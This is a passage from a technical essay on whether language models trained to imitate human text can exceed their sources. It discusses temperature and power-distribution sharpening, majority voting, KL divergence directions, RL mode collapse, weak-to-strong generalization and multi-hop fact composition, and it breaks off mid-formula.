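The most recent models come closer to the ideal predictor. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves, compared with about 52 per cent for the original Maia on the same test. Despite the paper's title, Maia-3's network design is unrelated to the ChessFormer models. The paper doesn't report Maia-3's playing strength, so we can't tell from it whether a more accurate imitator gains more from always playing its most likely move.

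The other half of the theory is that plain sampling brings no gain, and a chess model from November 2026 offers a good check on it. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) gave their network each player's remaining time and sampled its moves at temperature 1. In positions where players had less than 5 per cent of their time left, people blundered 11.6 per cent of the time and the model 11.4 per cent. A version that could not see the clock blundered only 9.5 per cent of the time, because it had learned an average of hurried and unhurried play. Better imitation therefore makes plain samples reproduce human mistakes more closely.

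### Questions that most people get wrong

A superintelligent system would have to do well on questions that most people get wrong. Voting can help with some of these, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 100 simulated experts who each knew a fifth of the facts and made unrelated errors. At temperature 0, the model got more than 80 per cent of the facts right. But they add that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote cannot always be relied on to beat the individual sources.

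Experiments with language models show how common shared errors can be. Most of the models in these experiments have had further training and are not pure oracles, so the results are better evidence about voting than about imitation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the 90.5 per cent of the best single model.

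Repeated answers from a single model have the same weakness. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4 per cent, while a single ordinary run scored 78.5 per cent. The runs tended to misread a scene in the same way, for example by counting one object twice when it appeared in two shots.

Voting works less well on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from the Qwen and Llama families on 198 difficult science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 per cent of the problems for Qwen and 66 per cent for Llama. The average score still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 per cent for Qwen and from 27 to 31 per cent for Llama, because voting raised that chance a great deal on a few problems. The 100-question example shows the same pattern, but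 here the right answer is not the most common one on a much larger share of questions.

Sometimes the right answer is not among the candidates. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 responses per question from each of three models. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43 per cent of cases. A better way of choosing could have corrected those cases, but not the other 57 per cent.

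Zhang and colleagues write that their result gives no evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond the ability of a human expert, and describe the effect as "just denoising of errors". That seems right for a single decision, since each move that ChessFormer plays at a low temperature is one that weak players often choose. But those players can't choose well for a whole game, so ChessFormer's game may be better than any of them could play. A majority vote can therefore make a system score higher on a test than every one of its sources, as it did in chess, but only to the extent that the sources make different mistakes.

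Taking the most likely answer may do harm on questions at the edge of human knowledge. Suppose one scientist in a thousand has the right answer to a problem, and the other 999 believe the same wrong theory. A model that matches these proportions gives the right answer about once in a thousand tries when sampled at a temperature of 1, but about once in a million at 0.5.

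## Mode-seeking over whole texts

A chess move is a single choice, but most useful answers are long texts, such as proofs or explanations. An operator can push an oracle towards the most likely token at each step or towards the most likely text as a whole. Both are forms of sharpening, which moves probability towards outputs the model already considers likely, without adding outside information. They give different results, and the most likely whole text is often a bad answer.

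### Covering every peak or settling on one

Without sharpening, a trained model spreads its probability widely, because its training loss is highest where it leaves something out. The KL divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions, depends on which of them comes first. If P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's, the two directions are

forward: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

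reverse: D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × log(Q(x)/P(x))

both summed over all texts x.

The forward direction averages over the texts that people write. It becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people write, and infinite if it gives none. The reverse direction averages over the texts that the model writes. It becomes very large if the model writes things that people almost never write, but grows only a little if the model leaves out something that people do write.

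Next-token training minimises the forward KL divergence. As Aboulalaâ points out, the network must therefore give some probability to everything in its data, and this breadth also lets it produce valid texts that nobody has written yet.

Suppose half of all historians date a manuscript to around 1400 and the other half to around 1500, with a standard deviation of ten years in each camp. A model that can only produce a single bell curve has to compromise. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) plots a case like this one. With these numbers, two candidate curves compare as follows:

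| Bell curve | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 1450, standard deviation 51 years | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Centred on 1400, standard deviation 10 years | 24.3 | 0.69 |

The wide curve has the lowest forward divergence of any bell curve, even though its peak is at 1450, a date almost nobody proposes. The narrow curve does far better in the reverse direction, where its divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69, even though it ignores half of the historians. This is why researchers call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking.

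The two directions give different results here only because one bell curve can't have two peaks. If the model could match P exactly, both divergences would be zero. A large language model can represent many peaks, so forward training brings it close to the full mixture of its sources, including their mistakes. A network that is too small may behave more like the wide curve and give probability to texts between the ones people write.

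### How reinforcement learning loses variety

RL usually maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse divergence from the starting model. This is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence between the trained model and the optimum given earlier, which is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore describes ordinary training on text as mode-covering and RL as mode-seeking.

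*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that RL-trained models tend to concentrate on a single way of solving a problem because of the reverse direction. The practical drawback, according to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), is that RL with automatically checked answers often lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, even though it raises accuracy on a single attempt.

The direction of the KL divergence is only part of the explanation. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the optimum often has a single peak, so even perfect training would lose variety. Their project page (2026) gives two reasons. First, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, an answer with 0.01 more reward than another becomes more likely relative to it by a factor of e¹⁰,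 or about 22,000. Second, if two answers earn the same reward, RL leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the base model writes one correct proof nine times as often as another, the ideal RL model does too, however small β is.

With no KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

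### The likeliest token and the likeliest text

The power distribution applies the idea of temperature to whole texts. It raises the probability of every complete text x to a power α above 1 and rescales the results:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(z)^α, summed over all texts z

As α grows, the probability moves to the most likely text. For a one-token answer, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/α. For longer answers it is different, as Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show with an example of texts that are two tokens long. The probabilities they print add up to only 0.9, so the ones here are slightly different. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and the model gives the four possible texts these probabilities:

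p(aa) = 0, p(ab) = 0.44, p(ba) = 0.28, p(bb) = 0.28

The most likely first token is b, with a probability of 0.56, but the most likely text is ab. A program that always takes the most likely token starts with b and produces a text with a probability of only 0.28.

With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each text. Texts that start with a then have a weight of 0.44², or 0.194, and those that start with b have 0.28² + 0.28², or 0.157, so a is the more likely start. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first tokens instead. The weights are then 0.194 for a and 0.56², or 0.314, for b. The gap widens with stronger sharpening:

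| Strength of sharpening | Starts with a at low temperature | Starts with a under the power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 44% |
| T = 0.5, α = 2 | 38% | 55% |
| T = 0.1, α = 10 | 8% | 98% |

The difference comes from what follows the first token. After a, the next token is certain, while after b it is a coin toss. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the power distribution gives each next token a weight of

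p(token)^α × ζ(token)

where ζ is the sum, over all possible continuations, of their probabilities raised to the power α. In the example ζ is 1 for a and 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5, for b, which cuts b's weight from 0.314 to 0.157. Low temperature leaves out ζ.

The two methods can also agree on the most likely first token but give it different probabilities. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), *a* is more likely than *b* under both, but the probability that a text starts with *b* is 0.213 under the power distribution and 0.308 under low temperature.

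Karan and Du think this matters for reasoning. A wrong step in a proof may be likely because many continuations follow it, even though each one is unlikely. The power distribution gives less weight to such a step. Nobody can calculate ζ exactly for a long text, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so every practical method is an approximation.

The power distribution also has a close connection to RL. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, take the logarithm of a text's own probability as its reward. The optimum is then

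p(x) × exp(log p(x)/β) = p(x)^(1 + 1/β)

before rescaling, which is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. An α of 4, for example, corresponds to a β of one third. Here the reward contains no information from outside the model, so an operator who samples from the power distribution gets the mode-seeking effect of RL and still has a pure oracle.

### Why the likeliest text can be useless

Machine translation gave some of the clearest early evidence. Translation programs usually look for a likely translation with beam search, which keeps a few promising partial translations and extends them word by word. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that found the most likely translation exactly. A partial translation's probability can only fall with each added word, so the program could drop any that was already less likely than the best complete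 translation found so far.

"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" (2019) used an exact search to find a translation model's most likely German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8 per cent of them, that translation was empty. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, the most likely translations scored 2.1, while those found by beam search scored 30.3. Beam search's output was good partly because it missed the most likely translation more than half the time.

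The trouble was that every extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, which favors short texts. For almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne made the program match the length of the human translation, exact search scored slightly higher than beam search (37.9 against 37.0) on the roughly half of the sentences where this was feasible.

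They treated the empty translations as a model error, but an ideal predictor could have the same problem. Suppose a good translation is 40 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.7, because other wordings would also be good. The whole translation then has a probability of about 6 in 10 million. If human translators leave one sentence in 100,000 blank, the blank is about 16 times as likely as this translation, although good translations together are far more common than blanks.

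Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the decision to look for the mode. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from their translation models. On average, the distinct translations among them covered 16 to 58 per cent of the total probability, depending on the languages. Because the probability is spread over so many texts, they consider the mode "essentially arbitrary". Empty translations were rare among the samples, and the samples matched human translations in length and word choice better than the output of beam search did. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is a poor choice but argues that researchers should still ask why it is bad.

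The most likely outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are more than 10²⁸ of those, so nobody will ever see 100 heads. A text that makes the most ordinary choice at every point is similarly unlike anything people write.

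Always choosing the most likely token also causes problems. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that methods that maximise probability produce bland, incoherent or repetitive text. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that 43 per cent of the short word sequences in such text were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. The models of 2019 were much weaker than today's, but newer ones still show some of these problems when operators sharpen them.

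Eikema and Aziz suggest drawing many translations and choosing the one most similar, on average, to the others. This is probably the nearest thing to a majority vote for whole texts. Like a vote, it needs no outside scorer and repeats any mistake that most of the samples share.

### The dispute over power sampling

Karan and Du tried to get the benefits of RL by sharpening alone. They approximated the power distribution with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, a standard tool for distributions that are too large to calculate. The sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, with odds that depend on how likely each is under the model. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block.

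They set α to 4 and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics with 7 billion parameters, along with a copy trained on maths problems using GRPO, a common RL method. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
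| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL (GRPO) | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of RL on mathematics and did better than RL on programming, which the RL training had not covered. But sampling at low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500.

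The sampler also generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated rewriting with estimates of ζ from trial continuations, which made sampling more than ten times faster at similar accuracy. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote mainly around the few positions where the next token is very uncertain, and reached 75.8 per cent on MATH500 with the same model.

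The Qwen developers also trained their models on text written by other models, so these are not pure imitation oracles. The experiments are still relevant because they measure what sharpening adds to a base model without any outside scorer.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the samplers never reach the power distribution. One of the faster ones develops 64 candidate texts in parallel and regularly copies the promising ones. Within 64 tokens, so few candidates held most of the weight that the set was worth only about eight independent samples, and by the end the candidates shared only six different beginnings. Changing α made little difference to how likely the final texts were.

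If the sampler is only searching for likely texts, a simpler search should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested a form of best-of-n in which the model wrote 16 texts at low temperature, and every 64 tokens they kept the four most likely and duplicated them. On MATH500, the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0 per cent with plain sampling, 63.1 at low temperature, 70.6 with the sampler and 70.0 with best-of-n. Best-of-n here ranks texts by the model's own probability, so the system still relies only on its training to predict text.

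They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. This failed with the base model, which began giving answers that were too short, for the same reason that the most likely translations in the 2019 study were empty. The samplers had avoided this problem only because they didn't sample accurately from the power distribution. An instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had learned to write answers of a reasonable length, did better with this training than with any other method. Its score rose from 73.1 to 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and from 35.9 to 41.0 per cent on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, gained about 5 points on MATH500 and almost nothing on GPQA.

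Sharpening whole texts can also make a majority vote choose the wrong answer. Suppose the right answer to a problem has a total probability of 60 per cent, spread evenly over 1,000 different solutions, while a wrong answer has a single solution with a probability of 5 per cent. A vote among ordinary samples will almost certainly choose the right answer. With α = 2, the right solutions have a combined weight of 1,000 × 0.0006², or 0.00036, and the wrong one has a weight of 0.05², or 0.0025. The wrong answer is then about seven times as likely as the right one.

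*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found a similar effect in practice. They drew eight solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Replacing ordinary samples with power samples lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. In one setting they examined closely, sharpening raised the total probability of correct solutions but raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer even more.

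### Whether likely answers are correct

All of this suggests that sharpening helps only where likely texts tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato prove an exact version of this. If R(α) is the average score of texts drawn from the power distribution, then

dR/dα = Cov(score, log p)

with the covariance taken over those same texts. It is positive if correct answers tend to be more likely than wrong ones, and negative if they tend to be less likely, as with a shared misconception. As a check, Tomihari and Sato also applied power sampling to a network with random weights. The texts became more likely under the network, but none of them was correct.

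The base models in Karan and Du's experiments already solved about half of the MATH500 problems, so likely answers were often right. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, turned to harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used two newer Qwen base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and trained a copy of each with RL. For each year's 30 problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

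| Model and year | Temperature 0.6 | Most likely token | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| 4 billion, 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| 8 billion, 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| 8 billion, 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling was never meaningfully better than always taking the most likely token, and it was usually worse. A variant that rewrote only at selected positions scored 9.8 per cent on all 120 problems from 2022 to 2025, against 10.0 per cent for ordinary sampling. Power sampling also increased the share of long answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent, and the share with no final answer, from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent.

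To find out what RL had added, Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the smaller base model write solutions, but used the RL model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, raised accuracy on the 120 problems from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the gain from RL.

Some of that gain came from the word "Alright", with which the RL model usually began. Making the base model begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. Also using the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed raised accuracy only to 14.7 per cent, so the base model needed different choices, not just more decisive ones. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which the RL model often wrote before checking its work, made the base model much worse.

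The borrowed tokens also preserved more variety than full RL. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how often at least one of 256 attempts at a problem was right, a measure known as pass@256:

| Model | Version | Single attempt | At least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Base | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| 4 billion | RL | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| 4 billion | Base with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 67.5% |
| 8 billion | Base | 19.8% | 68.3% |
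| 8 billion | RL | 28.3% | 66.8% |
| 8 billion | Base with borrowed tokens | 27.2% | 72.5% |

For the smaller model, the mixed system's lead over full RL is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. The comparison also somewhat favours the mixed system, because it runs two models at every step.

For a pure oracle, the base models' results matter more. The smaller one produced a right answer to most of the problems within 256 attempts, although only one attempt in ten was right. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But if many are real solutions, the model can write them but gives other texts more probability, so sharpening makes them even less likely. RL could favour them because its reward came from checking the answers, which provided information that isn't in the model's probabilities.

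The sampler may not have reached the power distribution on AIME, so the AIME results don't prove that the distribution is useless on hard problems. Talwar and colleagues' best result on GPQA came from matching the distribution more closely. They also found that mild sharpening, with α = 1.5, increased the instruction-tuned model's chance of solving a MATH500 problem at least once in many attempts, while stronger sharpening reduced it. A little sharpening may therefore make a model more likely to write correct solutions that it otherwise rarely produces.

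Still, sharpening seems mostly to make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve. On MATH500, power sampling slightly improved the per-attempt accuracy of the smaller of the two newer models. But over eight attempts at each problem, that model solved 400 of the 500 at least once with power sampling, compared with 408 with ordinary sampling.

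## Combining what different authors know

Sharpening changes how often a model gives an answer, but it doesn't supply the knowledge in the answer. A pure imitation oracle learns from both lawyers and cryptographers, so it may be able to combine knowledge that no single person has all of. The proof of the ceiling argument rules this out by assuming that every source is equally likely to answer every question (premise 2) and that the test questions resemble the training questions (premise 4), but neither assumption has to be true of real text and users.

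Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to outperform all its sources. In *skill denoising*, everyone writes about the same questions and their random errors cancel out, as in the chess experiment. In *skill selection*, the people who write about a question tend to be those who know the answer. In *skill generalization*, nobody knows the answer, but the model can derive it from facts that different people know. Denoising needs a low sampling temperature, but selection can work without one.

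### When the right specialist does the writing

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent of the time in the other's. Each also writes 90 per cent of the texts in their own field. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 60 per cent. On a legal question, a plain sample from the mixture is right with probability

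0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

and the same is true of cryptography. The model therefore scores 84 per cent, well above either source, at temperature 1.

The gain depends entirely on how much each person writes in each field. If both people wrote equally often in both fields, the model would score 60 per cent, by Proposition 1. If each wrote only 30 per cent of the texts in their own field, it would score 48 per cent, worse than either person. This could easily happen with subjects that attract more amateurs than experts.

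Theorem 2.1 in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* states the condition for two experts, a and b. Let g(a|x) be the probability that a is the one who answers question x, and rₓ(fₐ) the expected reward of a's answer. A plain sample can beat both experts only if

E[(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. Roughly, each expert has to write more on the questions where that expert is better. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, in both fields.

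The proof compares the model with each expert in turn. The model differs from a only when b answers, so its lead over a is the average of g(b|x) × (rₓ(f_b) − rₓ(fₐ)). Its lead over b is the average of g(a|x) × (rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)). If both leads are positive, so is their sum, which is the expression in the theorem. In the example, each lead is 0.24, the difference between 84 and 60 per cent.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose nothing changes in law, but the lawyer and the cryptographer are now both right 80 per cent of the time in cryptography, and each writes half of the texts there. The expression is still positive, at 0.24, but the model scores 82 per cent and the lawyer 85. The model does worse because the cryptographer is no better than the lawyer at cryptography and sometimes answers legal questions badly.

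Selection alone also can't make a plain sample more accurate than the best specialist on any single question. The model's 84 per cent beats both people on the whole test, but the lawyer is better at law. A prompt that reads like a law journal can narrow the gap by making a lawyer the more likely author. If lawyers write 99 per cent of such texts, the model answers 89.4 per cent of law questions correctly, and it can't exceed the lawyer's 90 per cent. On the scale of comparison, this is level 3 (better than every single source on a test) but short of level 4 (better than the best human in each field).

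Abreu and colleagues tested selection in their world of made-up facts, which contains about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. They divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each simulated expert a different accuracy, s, in each group. Overall, each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts in some runs and 10 per cent in others. An expert writing about an entity included a given fact with probability

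αs + (1 − α)

At α = 1, experts write about a group exactly as often as they are right about it. At lower values, they write more about things they don't know. The researchers trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs for values of α from 0.8 to 1. Its accuracy increased with α and came close to 100 per cent when there were enough experts.

This result is impressive given how little each source knows, but it probably doesn't come from selection alone. Suppose that one expert in a hundred knows a group of facts perfectly and the other 99 know nothing about it. At α = 0.8, each of the 99 still includes such a fact a fifth of the time, so together they write about 20 wrong statements for every right one. A plain sample would be right about 5 per cent of the time. The most likely answer can still be right, because the program that created the errors picked wrong entities at random, so each wrong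 answer is rare. This also explains the model's high score in the earlier experiment, where 100 experts made unrelated errors. If the 99 shared a misconception, it would outnumber the truth by about 20 to 1. Specialists therefore have to write a lot compared with everyone else combined, not just more than the typical amateur.

### Learning from a weaker source

A model that has learned from many people can also do better than a weak teacher who trains it on one particular task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reported the best-known experiments on this, which they carried out at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on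 those labels, mistakes included. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the larger one had recovered:

recovered share = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half of the gap.

In almost every setting, the student beat its teacher. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. A modified loss that strengthened the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. In predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered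 only about 10 per cent.

These results are evidence against the view that a model can never outperform the source it learns to imitate. But GPT-4 had already learned from a huge amount of text before it saw the teacher's labels, and much of that text came from better sources than GPT-2. Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak labels mainly draw out what the student had already learned. The experiments therefore show that a model can outperform a weak source when it has also learned from strong ones, but not that it can outperform all of its sources together.

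A student model can outperform its teacher even without prior knowledge. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025) for two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the second. The teacher has few units and learns from correct data, while the student has many more but learns only from the teacher's labels. The student can still have a lower error than the teacher if its training stops early enough. But the researchers also proved that the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does, so a student can't become nearly perfect by learning from a teacher that is only slightly better than chance. This limit also holds for a much broader class of models, including some whose features come from earlier training.

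This is compatible with Proposition 3 of Zhang and colleagues, because the two results involve different kinds of error. In Proposition 3, an imitator trained on a player who moves at random 90 per cent of the time can play perfectly. The random player makes a different mistake each time, so the best move is still the most common one. A teacher network always gives the same wrong label to the same question, so collecting more labels doesn't average the error out. People make both kinds of mistake, so neither result describes human text completely. It is also unclear how far the 2025 theorem applies to large language models, which learn their features during training.

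### Joining facts that no single author held

In both selection and weak-to-strong generalization, some source usually had the knowledge the model needed. Generalization goes further by combining knowledge from different sources. Suppose one author knows that a fictional character called Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned from both might be able to. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the entity that links the two facts, here Galadron Abyss, the bridge.

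Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that a model could learn to do this. A network could memorise the answer to every two-hop question in its training data, which takes one entry per question. Alternatively, it could store the single facts and learn a general procedure for looking up one after the other, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed cost for the procedure. If training favours the simpler solution, the network should learn the procedure once

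number of two-hop examples ≥ number of single facts + cost of the procedure

The procedure would then also work for facts from different authors.

To test this, the researchers gave each simulated expert a single group of facts and made the experts always right. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts, plus two-hop sentences, each combining two facts from the same expert. The test questions combined facts from different experts. With all 80,000 two-hop sentences, the model got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop sentences. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37 per cent, but rewording the two-hop sentences made no difference.

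So the model did answer some questions that none of its sources could. But 80,000 examples is well above the 54,500 facts in this world, so the simplicity argument seems to predict much better results. Zhang and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. An ordinary transformer handles the two lookups in different layers, so it needs a second copy of each fact for the second lookup. With two copies, the procedure would need about 109,000 entries, and memorising 80,000 answers would be simpler.

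Zhang and Chen trained several designs on made-up facts, then tested them on questions that required linking two facts through a shared item, the bridge, that had never played that role in training. An ordinary transformer and two designs from earlier work never got more than 1.2 per cent right. Zhang and Chen then built a network that runs the same layers twice and feeds the bridge back in as if it were an input word. Under next-token training, the best version's peak accuracy averaged 78 per cent, but its accuracy later fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

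Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with facts in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and a few details such as a birthday and an employer. GPT-2 learned the single facts almost perfectly, but correctly answered only about 1 per cent of questions such as when someone's friend was born. Adding training text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions about them to as much as 76 per cent. For people who had never appeared in such text, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, which often mention related facts together, could have the same effect.

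Real text may help somewhat. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two made-up facts but could succeed when one of the facts was real. But scale alone has not been enough at moderate sizes. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested base models with up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles that included every necessary fact in the prompt. A typical prompt contained Ann's birth year and the fact that Bob was born in the same year, and the model had to give Bob's birth year. With three possible years, no model reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50 per cent on the puzzle alone but lost most of their advantage over guessing when it was surrounded by 500 tokens of unrelated text.

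Much stronger models can do this to some extent. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" Without writing any intermediate steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly, while the older GPT-4 answered 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. These models have also had other kinds of training, so the results show that a network can combine facts this way, but not that it would learn to do so from imitation alone.

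All these tests require the network to find the bridge silently. The task is much easier if the network can write the bridge down first, because each step is then an ordinary question that some source has answered. When Abreu and colleagues trained their model to name the bridge before answering, its accuracy on questions that span experts rose from 34 to over 60 per cent. They note that this turns generalization back into selection. The model is still a pure oracle if people wrote the worked examples, because the extra step is more predicted text. The failures of silent composition are therefore a weaker objection to a pure oracle than they seem, at least for questions that people know how to break into steps.

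### How much lies undiscovered in published text

In the 1980s, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected the work of two groups of authors who each had half of an answer. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help patients with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels tighten in the cold. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might help these patients, but nobody had proposed this, and the citations did not reveal the link. Swanson later reported a controlled trial with 32 patients, from which the researchers concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold.

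Swanson and Smalheiser's *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996) calls two sets of articles complementary if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone. An oracle that has read everything seems ideal for finding such pairs, and there could be a great many. In the made-up world of Abreu and colleagues, 54,500 facts produce about 150,000 two-hop facts, over 40 per cent of which join facts from different experts. In Zhang and Chen's denser world, 5,000 facts produce 50,000 two-hop chains, and each further hop multiplies the number of chains by ten.

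Most of these combinations would be worthless, though. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) agrees that the work suits machines, because it involves more reading than any person can do, but warns that most paths between concepts in a large network of knowledge have no scientific meaning. Even sensible paths become less reliable as they get longer. If each link has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, a chain of two links holds 64 per cent of the time and a chain of five only 33 per cent. Someone then has to test the result by experiment, as the Albany researchers did for fish oil. Researchers have worked for decades on automating Swanson's method, but Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, still list the need for extensive manual curation among the unsolved problems. We also can't tell from a few striking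 successes how common such discoveries would be.

A further difficulty is that a pure oracle predicts what people would write. In 1985, a perfect predictor of medical articles would hardly ever have included fish oil in a list of treatments for Raynaud's disease, because nobody was recommending it. A user could probably have found it by asking which changes in the blood might help these patients, and then which foods cause those changes, since published articles supported an answer to each question. But the user would have had to think of asking about the blood, which was a large part of Swanson's discovery.

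### Finding structure that no author put there

The link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease was a new fact, but the reasoning behind it was familiar. Inventing a new method or concept seems different, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not capture this kind of "skill discovery". The boundary between the two is not sharp, though. In mathematics, every provable theorem follows from published axioms by known rules, so a long enough chain of familiar steps could in principle reach any of them. But if each step has ten options, there are 10⁵⁰ possible chains of 50 steps, and finding the right one may require ideas that no author has written down.

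Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a reason to think a predictor could learn such ideas. They argue that a model with limited computing power can learn more structure than the process that produced its data contains. This challenges the view that a model trained to match its data can at best recover that process.

They measure structure by the length of a program. For a time limit T, consider every program P that can calculate the probability of a dataset X, and generate such datasets, within that limit. The best of them, P*, minimises

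|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

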